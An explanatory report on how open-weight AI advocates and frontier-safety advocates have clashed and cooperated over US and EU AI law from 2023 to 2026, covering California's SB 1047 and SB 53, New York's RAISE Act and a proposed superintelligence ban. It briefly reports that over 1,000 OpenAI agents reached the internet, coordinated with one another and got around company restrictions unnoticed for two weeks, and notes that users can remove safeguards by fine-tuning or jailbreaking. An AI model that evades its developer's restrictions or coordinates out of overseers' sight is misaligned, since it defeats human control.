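# How advocates of open AI and advocates of frontier safety have clashed and cooperated

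## The two coalitions and the terms they argue in

Since 2023, two loose coalitions have tried to shape the law on artificial intelligence in the United States and the European Union. The open-AI coalition defends releasing AI models publicly so that anyone can download, run and alter them. (It is unrelated to the company OpenAI, whose best-known models are closed.) The frontier-safety coalition wants binding legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, because its members fear that such models could help cause mass deaths or slip out of human control. The two have fought over particular bills but have also, at times, asked legislators for the same things, chiefly published safety information and outside scrutiny of the large developers.

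Observers can usefully call each side a coalition because many of the same organisations sign open letters together and appear together on legislatures' lists of supporters and opponents. But neither side has a membership list or an agreed programme, groups within each disagree in public, and several companies and individuals have signed documents from both.

### What the terms mean

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a large set of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model's output moves closer to examples from an enormous quantity of text. The final numbers are the model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) to produce an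 output from an input. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the chip maker Nvidia released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model on any sufficiently large machine, without further help from the developer.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests over the internet, as with ChatGPT and Claude. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Some of these models need specialised hardware, as *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes, while others run on a personal device. Both sides accept that release is irreversible but disagree over how much this matters. The signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting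 such models, concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes that nobody can withdraw released weights.

The Open Source Initiative sets a stricter standard for open-source AI. Under version 1.0 of its definition, a developer must give everyone the freedom to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. So that people can exercise those freedoms, the developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data the developer cannot share may stay private if the developer describes it fully.

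The difference between open weights and open source affects what researchers can study. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Because Ai2 published the full training data and intermediate versions of the model, researchers could insert new information into the data and observe when the model retained it and when it lost it. They could not have done this with the weights alone. Policy documents often blur the distinction. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for legislators from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes open-source tools as ones whose code and parameters researchers and developers can access, without mentioning data.

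Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. It takes far less computation than the original training, so a small firm can adapt a model it could never have built. *MIT Technology Review*, in an article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that researchers had found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. A modified copy is a model made by altering a released one. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, used the term "covered model derivative", which also included exact copies.

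A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Legislators need something they can measure, and they have mostly chosen the total computation used in training, counted in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The staff analysis *SB 53* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that progress in AI has come mostly from scaling up training resources, so the frontier models at any moment are generally those that took the most computation to train. The same analysis mistakenly expands FLOP as floating-point operations "per second", which is a measure of a machine's speed.

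A compute threshold is the number of operations above which legal duties begin. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the European Union's 10^25. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about 400 million years to reach California's threshold.

### Who belongs to each side

The open-AI coalition grew out of free software and open culture. Its non-profits include Mozilla, known for the Firefox browser; EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases open models; and Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models for others to download, usually sides with them. People from all four signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered 1,821 signatures. The coalition's members believe that public access and scrutiny make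 technology safer, and that tight proprietary control concentrates power. But the signatories described their perspectives as "different, and sometimes divergent", including on how developers should release open models. In March 2024, Mozilla joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, in urging the White House and Congress to be very cautious about any rules on publishing open models (Mozilla, 2024).

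Companies joined the non-profits from the start. Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and Anjney Midha of the venture fund Andreessen Horowitz all signed the joint statement. By July 2026 companies were in the majority. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also signed the open-weights letter, but almost all of its signatories were businesses, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft.

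The frontier-safety coalition formed around two public statements in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research underlies modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

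From 2024 the coalition worked largely through state bills. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice, a student-founded advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 a year later with the Secure AI Project. Research groups such as Redwood Research supported both bills. Members agree that the most capable models could cause harm on a scale that companies' voluntary promises cannot be trusted to prevent, but they disagree about the remedy. The Future of Life Institute had asked for training to stop, but it also supported SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish information. Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", meaning SB 1047, which other members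 of the coalition had written and sponsored.

The overlap between the camps was most visible in the summer of 2026. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter. Within days, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other employees of frontier companies, 1,324 in all, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Elon Musk had signed the 2023 call for a pause, and his company SpaceX signed the open-weights letter. Others fit neither camp well. Hedlin, for example, accepts that users can often strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and concludes that the US government should pay for safer open-weight models.

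A third group cares most about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the power of a few large firms. It has sided with each coalition. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, both prominent critics of the large technology companies, signed the joint statement on openness. In 2025 TechEquity Action, Common Sense Media and the California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 53, the frontier-safety coalition's bill. TechEquity's published principles include tackling concentrated power, an aim that defenders of open models would share. These alliances are unsettled. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, signed the openness statement, and in June 2024 the foundation registered its position on SB 1047 as "support if amended".

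### Commercial interests

Both coalitions include organisations with no product to sell and companies with a great deal at stake. This distinction matters when weighing who asked for what, although it is not always clear-cut. Mozilla, for example, runs a venture fund.

*25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes what the first signatories of the July 2026 letter stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so more open models and developers mean more demand for them; in March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing power through its Azure cloud, and open models protect it from depending on a single closed supplier. Meta gives its Llama models away, which pushes down the prices that closed rivals can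 charge. Venture funds such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that cannot afford to train large models themselves. According to Tom's Hardware, every model developer among the original 25 signatories already published weights.

The closed laboratories have the opposite interest. 吕 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially for stock-market listings at valuations approaching $1 trillion. Those valuations rest on paid access to models that customers cannot get elsewhere. A free model of nearly the same quality threatens that income, and a rule that keeps such models off the market would protect it. 吕, a journalist, infers this from the companies' business models. 吕 also read OpenAI's absence from the letter as a defence of its commercial position, but OpenAI signed soon afterwards.

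Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported accusations that the company wanted to shield its closed models from competition. Amodei denied it. He wrote that banning American firms from using Chinese open-weight models would protect US companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal and Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. But the measures he does support, including tighter controls on chip sales to China, would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also told California's legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed. Such a rule requires little change from a company that already meets it and more from rivals that do not, though Anthropic argued, reasonably, that without the rule competition would reward laboratories for cutting back on safety.

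### A timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later.
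- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required precautions against mass-casualty harms.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law built on disclosure, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) records. It took effect on 1 January 2026.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signed an executive order that, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they judge too burdensome.
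- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking California's.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain.
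- 24 July 2026: Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, 25 in all according to Fortune (2026), launched the open-weights letter. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force in December 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028.

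### Three tests of a durable position

The coalitions' shared requests matter for policy only if they become and remain law. A position is durable if both coalitions supported it in writing (in a letter, a formal submission or a registered position on a bill), a legislature enacted it, and it survived later attempts to weaken it through amendment, in court or by another level of government.

Joint support is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can speak for either coalition as a whole. The best evidence is endorsement of the same measure by leading members of both, and a non-profit's endorsement is stronger evidence than that of a company whose business would benefit. Silence does not count as agreement. Enactment is easier to check, but it depends on the final text. California's legislators, for example, removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 shortly before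 they passed it.

Any judgment about whether these laws will survive is provisional. As of December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the executive order against state AI laws is barely a year old. New York's legislators rewrote their law before it took effect, and no developer has yet had to obey the resulting March 2026 version.

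## The case for openly released AI

In October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, Mozilla gathered signatures for the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Some politicians were considering licences for large language models. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), co-written by Mozilla Foundation president Mark Surman, warned that some people were using the fear of extinction to promote rules that would shut down open-source AI. Signatories of the joint statement included Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, and two government ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but they saw the same risks in proprietary technology. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can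 protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

Later statements were more guarded. In March 2024, 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote to the US Commerce Department, which was collecting evidence on open models. Their letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), states, "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial". Thirty economists, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. They thought openness generally helps developers build safe products, but acknowledged "vigorous debate" over whether it also helps malicious people.

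Much of the case therefore concerns the burden of proof. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted the government to act only on clear evidence of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and closed models already make possible. By that standard, someone who says that open models make disinformation easier would have to compare them with Photoshop and closed image generators. The economists compared open models to encryption. Many politicians in the early days of the commercial internet feared encryption would help criminals, but the economists thought the harm never came close to the economic benefit. The precedent is encouraging, but it shows only that people overestimated the danger of one technology, and AI models are still gaining new abilities.

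### Outside scrutiny finds flaws

Developers overlook faults in their own products, and outsiders find more of them when they can examine a system directly. Paying customers of a closed model see only its answers, so the coalition concludes that publishing models makes AI safer. The 2024 letter cited research showing that auditors with access to a model's internal workings can attack it more effectively and interpret it more thoroughly.

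Scrutiny of open models can also expose weaknesses in closed ones. Surman's written statement to a Senate forum, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), cited researchers who had used open models to develop a method for testing the safety filters of proprietary chatbots. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models, the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argued that a ban would hide the models from American security researchers while leaving them available to everyone else.

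But finding a flaw in a released model does not fix the copies already in circulation, and the access that helps auditors also helps people remove the safeguards. Developers can also give chosen researchers access to the weights without publishing them. The argument that openness helps auditors is stronger for fully open systems such as Olmo than for the open-weight models that most companies publish.

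### Open release keeps a few firms from controlling the technology

Very few firms can afford to train a frontier model. If they keep the weights private, everyone else must use the models on their terms, and the firms can raise the price, change the model or refuse a customer. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot take them away from the people who rely on them. Advocates of open release conclude that it limits the power of the leading firms, and that rules discouraging it will entrench those firms.

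Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early and dramatic case for open release in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that restrictions would bind everyone except the powerful, who could train their own models or get existing ones through bribery, blackmail or theft. The few groups that still had the best models might then become more powerful than any state. The economists argued more modestly that cheap, modifiable models let new companies challenge established ones and let charities try AI on unproven tasks that would not justify the price of a closed model.

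By 2026 people who made this argument worried about governments as well as companies. In June the US Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about cyberattacks, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) wrote that the suspension of Mythos had unnerved governments and companies, which saw that one country alone could cut off technology they used. He urged "middle powers" such as Canada and European Union members to build on open-source AI instead.

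Open models had also become much better. In 2023 their defenders had mostly asked governments not to shut off a promising alternative. In July 2026 Mozilla reported that the performance gap between open models and the best proprietary systems had narrowed to 3%, and that open models handled roughly a third of real-world AI usage while earning 4% of the revenue. (The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites the same report but puts the share of usage at 20%.) Restricting open models now would take away tools that many businesses already depend on. But the smaller gap also leaves less time to prepare for dangerous abilities, because closed models had usually revealed them first while open models were far behind, and the lag is now a matter of months.

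Openness has spread power only partly. Users have more choice of supplier than they did, but most still build on the decisions of a small number of developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), co-written by several Hugging Face researchers, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the company's site. In that data, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their dominance among open-weight models to unaffiliated developers, community groups and Chinese companies. But the Open Source Initiative notes that about 200 models, some 0.01% of those on the site, account for nearly half of all downloads.

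The most serious objection is that users of a free model still need computing power, further training and continuing oversight. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that only a few actors can currently provide these, and proposes public infrastructure alongside open models. Mozilla largely agrees about the problem. Its January 2026 strategy essay, *Owners, not renters*, described computing hardware as "the choke point" and admitted that closed systems were winning because they were easier to use.

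Users also cannot count on the next model being open. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary that defends open release, concedes that companies may publish expensive models only for as long as another line of business pays for them. Meta had by then suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models closed. Other companies gain from openness while holding power in other markets. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* observes that Nvidia benefits when many firms train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. In September 2026 Nvidia announced a deal to buy Hugging Face, and Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raised the possibility that Nvidia would steer developers towards its own products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised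 that the site would stay open to the whole industry and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's technology.

Mozilla has responded by extending its case for openness to the software around models. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that power is moving from models to this software, which determines what a system can see, remember and act on. Krikorian compares users of closed versions to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the code. If Krikorian is right, publishing weights is necessary for dispersing power but far from sufficient.

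### Duties that only a hosting company can meet

A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, block harmful requests, suspend customers and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do none of this once other people have copied the files. The host can therefore manage a law that requires every developer to prevent misuse, or that makes developers liable for what strangers do with modified copies, but the same law may stop the publisher from releasing anything. The coalition concludes that such a law favours closed models even if it never mentions open ones.

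The AI Frontiers commentary makes this argument in the most detail. It argues that closed developers can more easily comply with export controls, licensing and uncertain liability rules because they keep custody of their models. Legislators often exempt cheap or small models, but the commentary warns that this creates a "regulatory cliff" for open developers, who face open-ended liability with no clear way to comply once a model crosses the threshold. Open-AI groups raised similar concerns about SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter.

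Surman had told senators that open-source developers should act responsibly and reduce the risks of what they release, but that liability should not paralyse community projects. He also wanted the law to distinguish a small non-profit research group from a large technology company that releases models as part of its business strategy.

Critics can answer that the publisher's loss of control is the reason for concern. A developer who cannot withdraw a dangerous model chose to release it in a way that made withdrawal impossible, and it would be odd to give the developer lighter legal duties for that choice. Krikorian replies that a hosting company can revoke access only for its own customers. Many leading open-weight developers are outside Washington's reach, and two million open models are already on Hugging Face. These points are a good reason to doubt that American rules could remove existing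 models from the world, but they have much less bearing on whether a developer should publish a new model that is more capable than any of them.

The argument also applies only to duties that continue after release, since a publisher with enough money can test a model beforehand as well as a host can. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts this, and would let governments, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision.

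### Rules for uses rather than published research

Krikorian points out that one developer can build a nurse-advice hotline and another a scam-call operation from the same open model. Deployers know what the model is for, but its publisher usually does not. Laws on fraud, employment, health and consumer protection already cover many of these uses. On this view, legislators should regulate uses and deployers, not the publication of models.

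Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made this case in 2026 with an analogy described in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. He compares model weights to steel, paid access to a hosted model to an engine, and finished applications to cars. Governments crash-test cars, but nobody asks a steel mill to guarantee that its customers will never build anything dangerous. Delangue would put enforceable duties on companies that host models, because they have customers and can monitor abuse. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face itself distributes weights, the layer he wants left alone.

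The signatories of the March 2024 letter also warned that broad export controls on weights might violate the constitutional protection of speech. They cited two court rulings that treated the source code of encryption software as protected expression. One of those rulings had since been withdrawn, as they acknowledged in a footnote, and weights are harder to describe as expression than code that a person wrote. They preferred targeted enforcement, and gave the screening of customers who order biological sequences as an example of a useful downstream control.

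Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI-security company Gladstone AI, argued the opposite before a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). He said that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model, and that nobody can count all the uses of a general-purpose system, so he compared regulating each one to whac-a-mole. Punishing misuse also works poorly if the first misuse could kill thousands of people. The steel analogy is most persuasive for models without such abilities, and the two sides disagree little about those. SiliconANGLE reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom the coalition often treats as its chief opponent, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

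### Disagreement within the coalition

Surman himself rejected the strong version of this argument. In November 2023 he told senators to be sceptical of claims that the law should regulate AI only where companies apply it, because biases and a tendency to invent facts can arise during a model's original development, and the original developer is usually better placed to correct them. Eight days later, Willison (2023) quoted Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who held a very different view: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". Mensch compared language models to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware, and thought nothing in the models' behaviour justified changing the law. Surman and Mensch had both just signed the Joint Statement.

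Mozilla is among the advocates of open AI who want proportionate regulation. The Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* asks for enforceable rules and rejects self-regulation by companies. Surman also asked for a federal privacy law and stronger enforcement of competition law, which few of the coalition's corporate members would prioritize.

The other wing doubts that there is much to regulate. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* includes the claim that almost the entire industry outside Anthropic, including Google, does not believe in the risks "purportedly associated" with language models. That is an overstatement, since the head of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the instinct to treat open-source development as inherently risky "completely backwards".

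Both wings could sign the March 2024 letter because its signatories objected to broad restrictions without settling what should replace them. R Street and the National Fair Housing Alliance both endorsed it. Mozilla summarised one of its demands as "focus more on AI applications, not models". The word "more" made the demand acceptable both to people who wanted some rules for models and to people who wanted none.

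They also disagree about what counts as "open". Surman warned in 2023 that powerful companies were using openness as a façade, and the Open Source Initiative still insists on its stricter definition. Yet Mozilla signed the industry's July 2026 letter on open weights. Krikorian said that Mozilla does not always agree with the other signatories but supports the letter's substance, particularly its claim that openness may be an important path to safety.

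Some members have become more specific about the duties they would accept. Delangue has called for mandatory disclosure of any cyberattack by an AI agent, including the steps that led to it. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay, proposes separate rules for whoever controls each decision, just as the law sets different rules for carmakers, drivers and bars. It would let governments block the release of a model, open or closed, but only in rare cases.

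## The case for special duties on the most capable models

The frontier-safety coalition mostly worries about those rare cases. Its members think a few models, perhaps including some that companies are training now, could help cause so much harm that the law should not leave precautions to the developers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023, called reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". Its organisers thought experts found such fears hard to voice, and wanted each expert to see how many others shared them. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta had.

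The sentence proposed no remedy, which made it easy to sign. The pause letter of March 2023 had been more specific. Its signatories wanted the laboratories to pause and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, as the office of Senator Bernie Sanders recalled in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The laboratories kept training models. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed this call too, according to the encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban*.

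### What the most capable models might do

In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's sponsors said they feared that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also feared cyberattacks, or crimes by a model acting on its own, that did more than $500 million of damage. They conceded that no model could yet do these things, but thought that models trained in the next couple of years might.

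The evidence has since become stronger. A group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing the bill reported in June 2025 that models were adding to the risk of novices making such weapons and to concerns about loss of control. They thought the evidence for both had grown since their March draft. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, quoted their findings in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*.

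The public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had found a way onto the internet. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office. The agents were running inside a laboratory, so the incident is good evidence for duties on how developers handle their own systems but much weaker evidence that publishing weights is dangerous.

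Cyberattacks have worried some defenders of open models too. After a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws in October 2026, nicknamed "Black October", the open-model advocate Nathan Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI had "started to materialize". He also thought that the strain on emergency responders patching the flaws looked like "the system working".

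Scott Alexander, a writer who fears a takeover by superintelligent AI, is less worried about biological weapons. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed no one, and that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, do not scale. He argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that governments would react to the first extra deaths. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that a very large attack may come without a small one before it.

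### Developers know the most and bear little of the cost

A developer usually learns of a model's dangers before anyone else, because it runs the training and the tests, and it decides whether to go ahead. The developer keeps the income if the model succeeds, but strangers suffer most of the loss if the model helps someone cause a disaster, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Competition adds to the problem, since a laboratory that spends three months on tests may lose customers to one that does not.

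The coalition concludes that voluntary promises are not enough. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. But each company judges for itself whether it has reached that point. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Developers also decide alone, without shared standards, whether to publish a model's weights, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

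But if developers know more than legislators, legislators may write duties that miss the danger. SB 1047's sponsors dealt with this by letting developers assess their own models without waiting for a government agency's approval. That leaves the judgement to people who profit from a favourable answer, a problem the sponsors partly addressed by protecting employees who report violations.

### Nobody can recall a published model

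A developer that wrongly holds a model back can publish it a few months later, but it cannot withdraw weights that it should not have published. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, that difference is a reason to test it before publishing.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early and influential version of this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They argued that developers should not always open-source highly capable models, though they did not oppose open release in general, and they looked for other ways to achieve the benefits people want from openness.

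The argument depends partly on the fact that users can get around a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests so that the model ignores its safety training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, treats this and the impossibility of recalling a published model as the two main sources of risk. Hugging Face already carries thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards removed, according to Transformer. Some developers include few safeguards in the first place, as the essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out. The safety of a published model therefore depends on what it can do, and hardly on what its developer taught it to refuse.

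People who make sexual images of children with AI already prefer open models, according to a talk by AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks such material, found that they do so because the models run offline on their own devices, where there is little chance of moderation or detection. This is not a mass-casualty harm, but it shows that the difference between open and closed models affects which ones criminals choose.

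Critics can reply that closed models still give some warning. Alexander estimates that the best open models are about six months behind closed ones and thinks this leaves the world time to prepare. Governments may also keep some control after the developer has lost it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks governments can still use export controls at the right points.

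### Duties for a handful of developers

The sponsors of SB 1047 wanted it to apply to very few developers. They said it covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and no existing model was that large. Start-ups that built products on someone else's model would have had few or no new duties. A developer could still publish a covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked the hazardous abilities specified in the bill. The sponsors added that many leading developers already did similar tests, so the law would mainly have required the others to do them too.

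A $100 million cost threshold answers the fear that safety rules would crush hobbyists well, because no hobbyist spends that much on a training run. It does less for people who build on models that large companies publish. If a duty persuades one of those companies to keep its weights private, everyone who would have used them loses something, even though the law places no duty on them. A threshold based on computing power is also imprecise, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

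### Testing, pacing or stopping

Members of the coalition agree much less about what the duties should be. Some want the government to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in federal testing. According to Legisletter's guide to the bill, *S. 2938*, the bill's definition of deployment includes open-source release. In July 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory testing of capable models, both open and closed.

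Such a rule is worded the same for everyone, but its effect would depend on the test. A closed developer might pass by showing that its safeguards work, while an open developer would have to show that the model is safe without them, since users can remove them. This is why opponents see a disguised ban, and Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, accused Anthropic of advocating "what amounts to a ban on open-weights models". Supporters can answer that a stricter test is fair if the risk is greater. The disagreement would shrink if the testers said in advance which abilities would make a model unfit to publish, because open developers could then see whether their models were close to having them.

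Others want the ability to slow down. The employees who asked the US government in 2026 for tools to pace AI development included Meta's chief scientist and a few of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives (DW11, *DW11's Shortform*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said something similar about other countries in February. Since each is waiting for rivals, these statements don't commit either of them to a pause until a government or treaty binds all the competitors.

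### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced a much stronger measure in September 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States, pause work on advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write rules and approve models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

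According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of California's threshold. It would last until the department had its staff and rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, which would presumably include publishing weights.

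Several provisions would be harder on open developers than on closed ones. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include a system that people can "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A company that hosts its model controls who modifies it, but a developer that publishes its model would have to consider how anyone might modify it. The department would also supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. It could order a company to delete a model from its own servers, but it would have no practical way to find every downloaded copy.

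The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. The ban on possession matters most for open models, because if a published model turned out to have one of the traits, everyone who had downloaded it could be holding a banned system. Another of the traits is the capacity to automate AI research, and the bill's sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories already have, and adds that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Casar has said that the bill would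 not pause all AI. The pause applies only above a computing threshold, but the ban on precursor traits depends on what a system can do, and a model below the threshold might have one of them.

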